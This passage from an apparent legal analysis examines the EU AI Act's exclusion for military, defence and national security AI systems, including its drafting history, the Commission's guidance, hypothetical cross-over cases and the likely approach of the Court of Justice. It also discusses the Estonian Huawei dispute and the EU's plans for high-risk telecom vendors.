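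Under *ZZ* (C-300/11), a person must always learn the essence of the grounds for a decision against them, but the state can keep its evidence secret. For example, an authority could tell a car dealer that it objects to his partnership with a particular Russian company without revealing who informed on him. *ZZ* concerned an EU citizen's freedom of movement. The 2026 *Bukla* judgment (C-26/25), which Matevžič calls the latest reinforcement of the right to know, concerned Hungary's secret files on foreigners. Biondi would extend much the same protection to companies that bid for public contracts.

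Hungary's system also shows a problem with binding security opinions, because an immigration authority that does not know the reasons for an opinion cannot judge whether expelling somebody is proportionate. Biondi accepts binding opinions but avoids this problem by requiring the security authority to assess proportionality itself. However, a security service may not weigh a car dealer's interest in a contract fairly, so the judge's review matters a lot.

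Full access lets judges check whether a report is recent, concerns the right firm and supports the conclusion, but they still cannot easily tell whether an informant was lying.

### What governments object to

Denmark, the Czech Republic, Italy, Sweden and Finland told the Court that EU law does not apply to the Estonian permit rules because Estonia adopted them to protect its national security. In February 2026, Denmark's Ministry for Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness said that the ruling could affect its own country's telecoms security law and national risk assessments, according to MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026).

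Estonia and France argued that the Code did apply, although both had argued in the data retention cases that the ePrivacy Directive did not. Changing position did them little harm. Governments seem to object less to EU law when it supports what they have already decided to do, and Estonia could defend its rules as required by the Code and cite the EU's findings about Huawei.

Governments also have a practical objection. A state that removes equipment before an attack can rarely prove that the attack would have happened, but if it waits for proof, the network may already be compromised. The concerns about protecting allies' secrets and about judges' expertise apply here too.

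Ćapeta accepts much of this. She writes that the EU's courts cannot themselves assess the risk from a manufacturer, because that takes deep technical, political and security knowledge. The national judge checks that the authority did the assessment and can explain it. A judge who follows her would have reason to reject a ban that rests only on the words "national security", protects a domestic manufacturer, or gives operators an unreasonably short time to adapt. The judge would probably not reject a reasoned prediction that a company would obey its government, even if the prediction later proved wrong.

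This is a modest burden for a government that has prepared carefully. Denmark also could not have avoided the TDC NET ruling, which came from a Danish court, by arguing that EU law does not apply.

### The EU's own plan for high-risk vendors

While these governments were defending their right to decide alone, the EU was planning to take over part of the decision. Its 2020 5G toolbox is voluntary, and Just Security reports that only ten or eleven states had adopted concrete legal measures to restrict high-risk vendors. Sweden and Latvia acted early. Germany announced in 2024 that it would remove Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from the core of its 5G networks by the end of 2026.

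The Commission therefore wants to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act so that the EU could require states to exclude suppliers on a common blacklist within three years, according to BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*. Operators were still resisting the plan in mid-September 2026 (Euronews, *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown*).

Much of the dispute is about the cost of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, estimates it at up to €40 billion. Huang (2026) reports in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* that this is roughly three times the Commission's figure, while Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more* that it is four times.

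The two estimates do not cover the same networks. The most detailed breakdown is in a report by a Russian state news agency, Sputnik's *欧盟拒绝使用中国电信设备或致欧盟损失达400亿欧元* (2026), which relays GSMA's figures:

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Mobile networks | €3–4 billion a year for three years |
| GSMA | Mobile networks | €16–22 billion |
| GSMA | Fixed networks | up to €5 billion |
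| GSMA | Transport networks, which carry traffic between the others | €9–12 billion |
| China Chamber of Commerce to the EU and KPMG | Not specified | up to €57 billion |

The Commission's figure for mobile networks alone is €9–12 billion, so GSMA's is a little under twice as high. The rest of the gap comes from networks that the Commission's figure leaves out.

GSMA also has an interest in the answer. Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa* cites Iain Morris, an editor at the trade publication Light Reading, who writes that Huawei provides much of GSMA's funding, partly as one of the biggest exhibitors at its annual congress. Huawei says it had no role in the study. Morris considers GSMA a poor source on this subject but says its report is not necessarily wrong. The cost is large even on the lower figure, because Huawei has a quarter of the EU's mobile network market and ZTE another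 7%.

With a common blacklist, a national authority could justify an exclusion by pointing to the EU's decision, and an operator would have to challenge the blacklist itself. Three years is much less than the seven that Estonia's permit allowed for older equipment, so operators could more easily argue that the burden was disproportionate. Governments that told the Court that vendor bans are purely a national matter could make the same argument against the EU's plan.

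## What does the AI Act exclude, and how was the exclusion written?

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. The member states' governments added national security and worded the clause to cover companies as well as public bodies. The Court had recently held that a similar exclusion in the ePrivacy Directive covers only the state's own activities.

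### What an excluded system escapes

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the Act bans. They include social scoring, scraping photos from the internet to build face recognition databases and, with some exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems, such as those that identify people from camera footage or sort job applications, must meet requirements on risk management, data and documentation. Companies that sell general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are used in chatbots, have separate duties.

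Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026. The rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules will apply to a list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

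For now, the exclusion mainly exempts systems from the bans, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The police force with the camera-tracking software does not have to meet those requirements until December 2027. Older systems for public authorities have until August 2030, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

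### Article 2(3), clause by clause

The exclusion has three paragraphs, which the 2026 amendments left alone. The current wording is in the EU AI Act's *Article 2*.

Under the first paragraph, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law. The wording is nearly the same as in the GDPR. The Act also must not affect the member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state has "entrusted" with the work. A private firm that vets staff for an intelligence service could therefore benefit from the exclusion. The paragraph does not mention defence.

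The second paragraph contains the exclusion for AI systems, and most of its phrases matter:

- **"Placed on the market, put into service, or used."** A company places a system on the market when it first offers it in the EU, for money or free. It puts a system into service when it supplies it directly to the first user, or builds it for its own use. Each stage can qualify for the exclusion separately.
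- **"Where and in so far."** The exclusion can cover part of what happens to a system, which is why the camera software can be outside the Act for the intelligence service and inside it for the police.
- **"With or without modification."** There is no engineering test like the one for the Finnish army's turntable. An army can take a commercial program, change nothing and still use it free of the Act.
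- **"Exclusively."** A company that sells one system to both intelligence services and police forces cannot rely on the exclusion. The word is less clear for users, because software that an army and a police force both use does not, taken as a whole, have an exclusively military use. But together with "in so far", the word probably applies to each user separately.
- **"Regardless of the type of entity."** Unlike the first paragraph, this one does not require the state to have entrusted a company with anything. It seems to cover a start-up that develops targeting software on its own initiative and offers it only to armies.

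The third paragraph is about systems outside the EU. The Act normally covers a foreign system if someone uses its output in the EU. Suppose an American company analyses satellite images on its own servers and sends a European navy a list of ships that may be carrying weapons. The company is outside the Act as long as the navy uses the list exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the navy passes the list to customs officers looking for smuggled cigarettes, the navy's action may bring the company under the Act.

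Because Article 2(3) is a scope exclusion, a government does not have to justify relying on it, register the system, or tell anyone.

### AI systems, but not general-purpose models

The second and third paragraphs exclude "AI systems" and do not mention general-purpose models, which are components used to build AI systems. If a defence ministry builds a planning tool on a commercial model, the Act does not cover the tool, but the company that put the model on the market still has its duties under the Act.

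The omission of AI models from Article 2(3) may be deliberate. In a 2021 draft, the exclusions for scientific research also covered only AI systems. The final versions, in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), cover "AI systems or AI models", but the negotiators did not make the same change to Article 2(3). They may have thought that a model with many uses could hardly be exclusively military, or they may have overlooked the point.

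A ministry that trains a model for its own use is little affected, because the duties for models apply only to providers that place one on the market. A company that trains a general-purpose model for a single defence ministry is in a harder position, because commercial supply to one customer may well count as placing the model on the market. The company could turn to the first paragraph of Article 2(3), which is not limited to AI systems, but it would have to argue that the model concerns national security or that defence falls entirely outside EU law. The second argument looks weak because the EU legislates on defence procurement.

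### What Recital 24 adds

Recital 24 is part of the Act's preamble. It is not binding by itself, but the Court uses recitals to interpret the articles.

Recital 24 of the AI Act justifies the exclusion separately for defence and for national security. It bases the exclusion of military and defence systems on Article 4(2) TEU and on the special features of defence policy, which is subject to international law. On this reasoning, international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. The recital bases the national security exclusion on the member states' sole responsibility for national security, the operational needs of the work and the national rules that govern it.

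The argument from international law is strongest for weapons, because an army must distinguish soldiers from civilians whether or not software picks the target. International law provides much less guidance on a program that ranks applicants for an army desk job. The argument from national rules depends on how good those rules are.

Artificialintelligenceact.eu has the full text of the recital, which also deals with systems that change hands or serve several purposes:

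| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Someone uses a military or national security system for another purpose, even temporarily | Yes. Whoever uses it for the new purpose should make sure it complies |
| A company markets a system for both excluded and other purposes | Yes. The company should make sure it complies |
| An army or intelligence service uses such a mixed-purpose system for its own excluded purpose | Not to that use |
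| An army or intelligence service uses a system sold for civilian or police purposes | Not to that use |

The first rule makes the new user responsible for compliance, even when the new purpose is humanitarian. If an army lends its drone software to a rescue service after a flood, the rescue service should ensure that the software complies with the Act. This could be difficult if the software is high-risk, since the rescue service did not develop it and the army may have classified the technical documents.

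The mixed-purpose rule could limit the exclusion's effect. Writing on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou points out that intelligence services may lack the money and capacity to develop AI without industry. A company that sells to both them and the police would have to build either two versions or one that complies, and she doubts that a version only for national security would be profitable. She may be right about standard products. But even if a service buys a compliant system, its use of that system is not subject to the Act's bans or to the duties of deployers, the Act's term for professional users.

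### From military purposes to national security

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Its preamble limited the exclusion to uses that fall solely under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations in the second half of 2021, changed the phrase to "military or national security purposes" and justified the addition with Article 4(2) TEU. The Council had already asked for a similar exclusion in the proposed ePrivacy Regulation in February 2021, four months after the Court's data retention judgments. That exclusion would have covered national security work by both public authorities and private operators. Vogiatzoglou sees the request as a response to the judgments and describes the AI Act's provision as almost a verbatim copy of the ePrivacy exclusion.

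The Council's agreed position of December 2022 went further than the Slovenian text. It dropped the word "exclusively", added defence, and excluded systems for any military, defence or national security activity, whoever carried it out. It also excluded foreign systems whose output was used in the EU for such activities. Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's sentence unchanged, so systems for national security would have stayed under the Act.

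In the December 2023 deal, the governments got most of what they wanted: the exclusions for national security and defence, and the clauses on private entities and foreign output. The deal also restored the word "exclusively" from the Commission's and Parliament's versions, but the word is missing from the opening sentence of Recital 24, which closely follows the Council's 2022 text.

The Council's announcement of the deal described a slightly narrower exclusion than the one in the final Act. It excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, and listed national security only among the powers that the Act would not affect. The final text lists it there and also among the excluded purposes. Either the announcement was imprecise or the negotiators widened the clause in the following weeks while turning the deal into legal text.

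Lobbying over the Act's police rules is better documented than lobbying over Article 2(3). *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the London civil liberties group Statewatch, found that governments worked hard to weaken the Act's safeguards and that the French authorities played a key role. Statewatch also obtained a document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, took credit for changes to the Council's position on matters such as remote biometric identification, fingerprinting and the publication of police systems. Because the police won exceptions inside the Act, they have somewhat less reason to present their work as national security.

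### Civil society's objections

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a legal organisation based in The Hague, set out the main objections in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* while the Slovenian text was under negotiation. Seven other groups, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, signed the paper.

It argued that the Act would not interfere with national security policy, because it only sets minimum standards for products. An intelligence service would still decide whom to investigate, but its software would have to be accurate, robust and secure. Without those standards, governments might use unreliable systems where mistakes do the most damage. They could also bring back banned practices, such as live face recognition in public places, by classifying them as national security measures.

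This argument works better for the high-risk requirements than for the bans, because a security service can still do its job with software that has to be accurate, while a ban on live face recognition limits its methods.

ECNL also argued that nobody can tell in advance which technology is exclusively for national security. A developer will not build one system for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat, and governments allegedly used Pegasus for police work too. The final text partly addresses this objection by requiring systems marketed for both purposes to comply. The objection still applies when a system is used, because somebody has to decide whether investigating a particular gang is police work or national security.

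The groups wanted to limit the military exclusion to operations that military forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. For national security, they wanted a test of strict necessity and proportionality in each case, but the amendment they drafted does not contain that test. It provides that national security exemptions would not affect the application of EU law to activities that are "subject to Union law", but does not specify which activities those are.

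Vogiatzoglou reports that civil society groups kept up their criticism after the deal. They feared that governments would use the exclusion beyond genuine national security work, for example in border management. Statewatch thinks the exclusion appears to conflict with the Court's case law and expects long, expensive litigation.

The governments' strongest practical argument for the exclusion is secrecy, because the documentation and registration that the Act requires for high-risk systems could reveal an intelligence service's capabilities. But the Act already addresses this problem for the police, whose high-risk systems are registered in a non-public section of the EU database. The EU could have made a similar arrangement for intelligence services, perhaps with security-cleared inspectors, though it is disputed whether the treaties would have allowed it to impose one.

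### How the Commission reads the exclusion

The main guidance is the non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the European Commission published two days after the first bans took effect.

In the Commission's view, the exclusion depends on the purpose of the system and not on who operates it. The Commission adopts the Court's 2020 definition of national security and notes that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. It also gives examples:

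- A company that offers a face recognition system for both law enforcement and national security must ensure that the system complies with the Act.
- An intelligence agency may use live face recognition to gather intelligence, or have a private operator do it, and this use is outside the Act.
- The police are always under the Act when they use AI to prevent, detect or investigate crime or to protect public security.
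- Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, are under the Act too.

The private operators that the Commission mentions all work for a state. The Commission does not discuss companies that develop security products without a government contract, although the second paragraph of Article 2(3) seems to cover them.

The European Commission also quotes the Court's principle that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable, but it leaves out the words "the mere fact". Without them, the sentence appears to mean that EU law applies to every national security measure. The Commission cannot have intended this, since three paragraphs later it treats the intelligence agency's face recognition as excluded. The Commission does not explain how the Court's principle fits with an exclusion that the legislators wrote into the Act.

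According to the guidelines, the AI Act's bans on use apply to a user even if the provider's terms prohibited the banned use. If a company sells a system only for national security and a police force uses it for a banned practice, the police cannot cite the national security label as a defence.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published for consultation in May 2026, could help interpret the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3). Their chapter on general principles does not discuss that article, but it explains how to establish a system's intended purpose. The Commission would consider the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. A provider cannot exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while its sales material promotes them. By the same logic, a company could not label its camera software "for national security only" and then demonstrate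 it at police trade fairs.

### How other laws word their exclusions

Other recent laws exempt security work in different ways. The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for essential services, and the Data Act governs access to data from connected products. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights.

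| Law | What it leaves out | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (2024) | AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes; states' national security powers | Purpose |
| GDPR (2016) | Activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security | Kind of activity |
| NIS2 Directive (2022) | Public administration bodies working in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement | Type of body |
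| Data Act (2023) | Areas outside EU law; states' powers over public security, defence and national security | Division of powers |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Products "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence; products specifically designed to process classified information | Product's design |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | National defence; states need not apply it when protecting national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law | Subject matter |

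The Data Act's wording is very close to the first paragraph of Article 2(3) of the AI Act, including the clause on entities that a state has entrusted with a task. But the Data Act has no equivalent to the second paragraph, which exempts the AI systems themselves.

The Cyber Resilience Act's exemption depends on what a product was designed for, so an ordinary translation program would normally have to meet the Act's security requirements even if an army buys it. The AI Act excludes the army's use of the same program because of what the army does with it.

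Contractors are better off under the AI Act than under NIS2. NIS2's exclusion covers public bodies, but a company that works exclusively for those bodies remains subject to the directive unless the state exempts it from certain duties. The AI Act's exclusion automatically covers the company's work if its purpose qualifies.

The Council of Europe's AI convention gives states much of the same freedom over national security, but on the understanding that they respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains no such condition, although member states must still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. Vogiatzoglou finds even the AI convention's conditional exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no exclusion for national security.

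## Which uses of AI would fall inside the exclusion?

The exclusion would cover nearly everything that an army or intelligence service does with AI for its own security tasks, including work it contracts out to a company. It would not cover selling the same software to border police or a private security firm, or a police operation that a government relabels as national security. The AI Act begins to apply when a system is put to civilian use, but the records that a civilian developer would have had to keep may not exist.

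### Who becomes responsible when a system crosses over

Under Recital 24, anyone who uses a military system for another purpose should make sure it complies with the Act. Article 25 is the binding rule on who takes over a provider's duties. In the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those duties pass to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

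The new provider must write technical documentation, check that the system meets the Act's requirements and keep the documents for ten years. The original provider must help by handing over its own documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But it has no duty to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, which a defence supplier could do in every contract.

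It is also doubtful whether Article 25 binds a supplier that has sold only to armies, because the Act did not apply to those sales. A police force that takes over military software would be wise to secure the documents by contract. The Commission was still writing guidelines on these responsibilities in mid-2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

The deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, have trained people oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A public authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Most of these duties apply only from December 2027.

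### Targeting software sold to border police

A company builds software that an army uses to find people and vehicles in drone footage, follow them and rank them as possible targets. Three years later the company removes the link to the weapons and sells the rest of the software to border police, who want to spot people crossing at night.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Software that a company supplies only for military use is therefore outside the Act, but the Act applies once the company offers it for border control. The software would then probably be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those for detecting, recognising or identifying people in border control.

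The company would be the provider, since it is selling the system for the new purpose, and the border police would be the deployer. If the army lent its software to the police, nobody would have sold anything for border control, so the police would have to check compliance themselves before using it.

By then, the company might be unable to show where the training footage came from or whether it represented the people the police will be watching. Software trained on footage of soldiers and military vehicles may do badly with families carrying children. The army may also have classified the test results. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, interviewed in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), disputes that military AI is ungoverned, because defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards. Some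 documents would therefore exist, but a test of whether the software works in fog, for example, does not measure how often it mistakes fishermen for smugglers.

The main doubt is about which tasks soldiers and police are each performing at the border. A government may send soldiers to patrol alongside the police because it believes a hostile neighbour is organising the crossings. Stopping an armed incursion is defence, while deciding who may enter is border control. If both groups use the same AI system, the border police's use falls under the Act, and whether the soldiers' use does depends on what they do with the information.

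### One product for a defence ministry and private security firms

Some products serve both military and civilian markets from the beginning. Suppose a company sells cameras that recognise faces near a fence. A defence ministry buys them for its bases, and security firms buy them for warehouses and shopping centres.

The mixed-purpose rule in Recital 24 settles most of the case of a company that sells a remote biometric identification system to both a ministry and private firms. The company has to make the product comply with the Act, while the ministry's own use stays outside it. Remote biometric identification is on the high-risk list whoever uses it, so the company cannot avoid the requirements by selling to private firms.

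The security firms would have the ordinary deployer duties. They would not normally have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, because among private firms that duty mainly covers those that provide public services. The ban on live face recognition would not apply to a guard protecting a shop, because it concerns law enforcement, but data protection law would still apply. If the police hired the firm to look for suspects, the ban would apply, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the authorities.

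A company could try to avoid the mixed-purpose rule by selling separate defence and commercial editions. Article 2(3) excludes systems "in so far" as they have an exclusively military purpose, so the defence edition could qualify. But the Act does not specify how different the two must be, and has no equivalent of the design test in procurement law. Two editions with the same code and different logos look like one product, so the company would have a better claim to the exclusion if it trained a separate model for each.

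The documentation should be more complete here, because the company knew from the start that it had civilian customers. Gaps would appear later, through updates. If the company improves its face recognition with footage from military bases and adds the improvement to the commercial edition, it has to account for that data too, but the ministry may not let it describe the footage or even say which bases it came from.

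### An intelligence service's order to a phone or cloud company

An intelligence service might order a phone company to run software on its customers' records and report anyone whose calls and movements resemble those of a terrorist cell. The AI Act would not apply to the service or the company, because the exclusion also covers private operators working for an intelligence service.

But the Act leaves EU privacy law in place, so the conditions the Court set in 2020 for automated analysis of phone records would still apply. Because those conditions rule out software that develops its own criteria, the service could be exempt from the AI Act and still be barred from using much of what people now call AI.

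A cloud company that only stores files is probably not a communications provider, so the GDPR would apply instead. That gives the state more freedom, because the Court set its detailed conditions for communications data.

The exclusion becomes doubtful if the company uses the results for its own purposes, such as cancelling the contracts of flagged customers to protect its reputation. This use would not be exclusively for national security, but the Act might still do little for those customers, because its high-risk list covers credit scores and some insurance and does not mention phone contracts. They would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

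If the company also offered the same software to the police, it would become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, because the software would profile people in criminal investigations. If the software predicted crimes solely from people's profiles or personalities, the Act would ban it for police use, although the intelligence service could keep using it.

The company would also lack some of the most useful evidence. The service chose the criteria and knows which flagged people turned out to be harmless, but it has no reason to tell the company. Without that information, the company can't calculate how often the software flags the wrong person.

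### Facial recognition at a demonstration

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned gatherings that breach the country's child protection law, a measure aimed at Pride marches, and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attend anyway. Participants risk a fine. The government justified the ban as child protection, but it or another government could later do the same thing and call the march a threat to national security.

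Identifying marchers to fine them is police work, which stays inside the Act even if the minister labels it national security. A peaceful march does not meet the Court's definition of national security, because it does not threaten the state's basic structures.

If the police compare faces live, the ban on real-time identification applies. Its exceptions cover only searching for certain victims and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects of listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They do not cover identifying people for attending a banned march. Even within the exceptions, national law must allow the practice, and a court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In urgent cases the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

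A government could try three ways around this:

- **Wait.** If the police compare photographs the next day, the real-time ban does not apply. Separate rules will require authorisation for searches for suspects and forbid untargeted use by the police, but they belong to the high-risk duties that have not started yet. Short delays do not help, because the definition of real-time includes them.
- **Call it a petty offence.** The Act defines law enforcement by reference to crimes and threats to public security. The European Commission lists predictions about administrative offences as outside the separate ban on crime prediction, so a government might argue that a fine for marching is not law enforcement either. But controlling a banned demonstration looks like protecting public security, which the definition includes. This seems a better argument than national security, though still a weak one.
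- **Use the intelligence service.** The service could run the cameras and pass a list of names to the police, who would never touch the system. Recital 24 refers to using the *system* for another purpose, which leaves room to argue that using its output is different. The better answer is that a service that identifies people so that the police can fine them is not using the system exclusively for national security.

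The last route is the hardest to detect, because the police could say only that they received information. A marcher who is fined would need a judge willing to ask where that information came from.

If the police kept the system and used it against pickpockets the following summer, they would be the deployer and would have to assess its effect on rights, register it and notify the authorities of each live use. The vendor would be the provider. If nobody had treated the first operation as covered by the Act, it might have left no authorisations, no impact assessment and no record of how many innocent people the system matched. That record would matter because the preamble, in the Council of the European Union's text, warns that such systems can be less accurate for people of a particular age, ethnicity, sex or disability.

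Enforcement has been slow in any case. A year after the first bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any action under them. Responsibility is also spread across many national bodies.

### A general-purpose model for a defence ministry

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of general-purpose models, that gives the forces access to its models. Such an agreement may involve three things that the AI Act treats differently: the model, the tools the ministry builds on it, and the everyday uses of those tools.

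The model stays inside the Act, because the relevant paragraphs of Article 2(3) exclude only AI systems. A company that also sells its model commercially keeps its documentation duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The law is less settled for a model that a company trains for one ministry and never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, writes that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. She is mainly concerned with models that companies use internally, but a supplier should not assume that secrecy takes its model outside the Act.

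A planning tool that the ministry builds on the model is excluded as long as it serves only defence. But if staff use the model to rank applicants for a civilian office job, a lawyer could argue that this is recruitment, which is on the high-risk list, rather than defence. In the Austrian GDPR case, the Court held that even a security agency must follow the GDPR in its "other activities". Because the AI Act is worded differently, the ministry could reply that an army cannot function without staff, though this argument is stronger for an intelligence analyst's post than for a cleaner's.

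A civilian ministry that takes over the planning tool may become its provider, for example if a welfare office uses it to decide who gets benefits. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a user who chooses a high-risk use for a general-purpose system may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. How the supplier presents the product also matters, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A company that advertises its assistant for any task without excluding high-risk uses may find it harder to leave all the responsibility with its customer.

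The welfare office could get documentation on the underlying model, because the Act requires model providers to supply it to companies and authorities that build on their models. But that documentation would describe the model only as the developer released it. It would not cover the classified documents the defence ministry used to adapt the model, or the ministry's instructions and tests.

Where the Act does not apply, a ministry's contract with its supplier may be one of the few specific limits on how it uses a model. Besliu reports that the American developer Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A supplier that depends more on the ministry's money may give in to such pressure.

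### Companies and projects that already mix the two

These cases are hypothetical, but the suppliers have mixed interests already. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that some European companies develop military AI and also provide products for law enforcement. Two of the companies in her article take part in projects under the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development with EU money:

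| Project | Company | What the project develops | Funding | The company's other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaRADAI | Hensoldt, one of several partners | AI for military settings with little data | €18 million | Mission computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft |
| EU-GUARDIAN | Indra, which leads it | Automated handling of cyber incidents on military networks | €13.5 million | IndraMind, a system for both defence operations and civil infrastructure |

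This does not show that technology from either project has ended up in civilian products. Hensoldt says nobody has used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. It declined to answer questions about FaRADAI and referred them to the project's coordinator and the EU. Besliu objects that neither company has explained what stops data, tools and knowledge from passing between its military and civilian work.

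The EU might not notice, because according to Gambula's article, no EU institution has the authority to track AI systems from the fund once a project ends. A Commission spokesperson described the fund as a research and development instrument that "does not go further than that". The US defence department has a central office that oversees AI from development to use. Gambula thinks the EU could not copy this, because its members keep control of their own defence.

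### The leak into civilian life and the drag on defence

The Act applies once a military tool enters civilian use, so critics of the exclusion overstate the problem when they fear that such tools will go unchecked. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi more accurately told Besliu that a check at that point comes too late. Regulators can test a finished system, but by then they cannot fully examine how its developers gathered the data or what assumptions they made. Ajanovic also argues that military systems treat people as potential threats, and that this stays in the design. The border case supports him, because the police can retrain the software but won't know what to correct if nobody recorded what data it was trained on.

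Defence specialists have the opposite worry. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, argues that civilian rules will affect armies in spite of the exclusions. She describes several ways this could happen:

- **Fewer or weaker tools.** Rules on general-purpose models could change what developers offer, and armies buy the same models as everyone else.
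- **Higher prices.** Limits on police AI could shrink the market for surveillance and counter-terrorism tools, so that defence buyers bear more of the development cost.
- **Exposure.** A register of commercial models could help an enemy who learns which ones military tools depend on.
- **Courts.** Judges' interpretations of civilian law could affect liability when armed forces use AI outside operations.

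PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, sponsored the report, and Cheverton presents these effects as possibilities. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so any drag so far comes from preparing for them. Armies can still buy software that does not comply, if a company will make it for them. The price argument is stronger, because a small company may not want to maintain a separate military version for one ministry. In the camera case, the ministry would probably pay part of the compliance cost through the price, even though it has no duties itself.

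The critics' worry seems better founded, because it follows from how the exclusion works, while the drag depends on how companies respond. But the two sides agree more than they appear to about records. Cheverton advises defence buyers to align their technical standards with civilian ones where possible and to adopt civilian tools for assessing risk. She recommends this to save money, but it would also give military developers much of the documentation that a border force or welfare office would later need. Ajanovic would go further and put binding safeguards on the military systems themselves, which the member states kept out of the Act.

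## Would the Court read the AI Act's exclusion as narrowly as earlier ones?

The Court would probably let companies as well as public bodies benefit from Article 2(3) of the AI Act, but it would interpret "exclusively" and "national security" strictly. This prediction is based on older cases because there appears to be no judgment on the article as of early December 2026. Some of the older rulings rest on principles that apply to any security exemption, while others rest on the wording of a single directive, which differs from the AI Act's.

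### Reasons to expect a strict reading

In *Angela Maria Sirdar v The Army Board* (1999) (C-273/97), a case about the British Royal Marines, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the treaty has no general exception for public security because such an exception "might impair the binding nature of Community law and its uniform application". The AI Act would have the same problem if each government decided for itself what counts as national security. A face recognition system might then have to comply with the Act in one member state but not in another.

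That passage concerned derogations, and Article 2(3) is a scope exclusion. But the Court has also interpreted scope exclusions strictly, as in the Latvian case about drivers' penalty points.

A government does not have to justify relying on a scope exclusion, but a court hearing a challenge must find out what the system is for, and usually only the government and its supplier know. A judge would probably expect them to explain the system's purpose at least in outline, in private if necessary.

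The word "exclusively" gives judges a reason to look beyond the government's own description. The design test from the Finnish turntable case does not fit Article 2(3), which also covers unmodified systems, but a judge could still examine the contract, the supplier's advertising, who has access and where the results go. An intelligence service's system is hard to describe as exclusively for national security if immigration officers have accounts on it.

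The treaties do not define "military purposes", as ECNL noted in its 2022 paper. The treaties' chapter on common defence covers peacekeeping, rescue work and conflict prevention, and lets the EU use both civilian and military means for them. ECNL asked whether the Act would apply to an army that uses face recognition on a humanitarian mission. Under a strict reading, handing out food is not a military purpose even when soldiers do it. Governments can reasonably reply that the final text also excludes "defence" purposes and that Recital 24 refers to the common defence policy.

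The boundary of national security is even harder to draw. Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog that EU legislation describes public security in terms very similar to national security, including threats to institutions, to the survival of the population and to military interests. She objects that developers cannot apply the Court's distinction between the two when they put a system on the market, because nobody knows yet which threats it will be used against.

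Her objection makes the Court unlikely to apply its data retention test to the AI Act unchanged. If the exclusion depended on the current level of threat, the same software could come under the Act whenever a terrorist alert ended. The Court would more likely ask what kind of activity the system serves, as it does under the GDPR.

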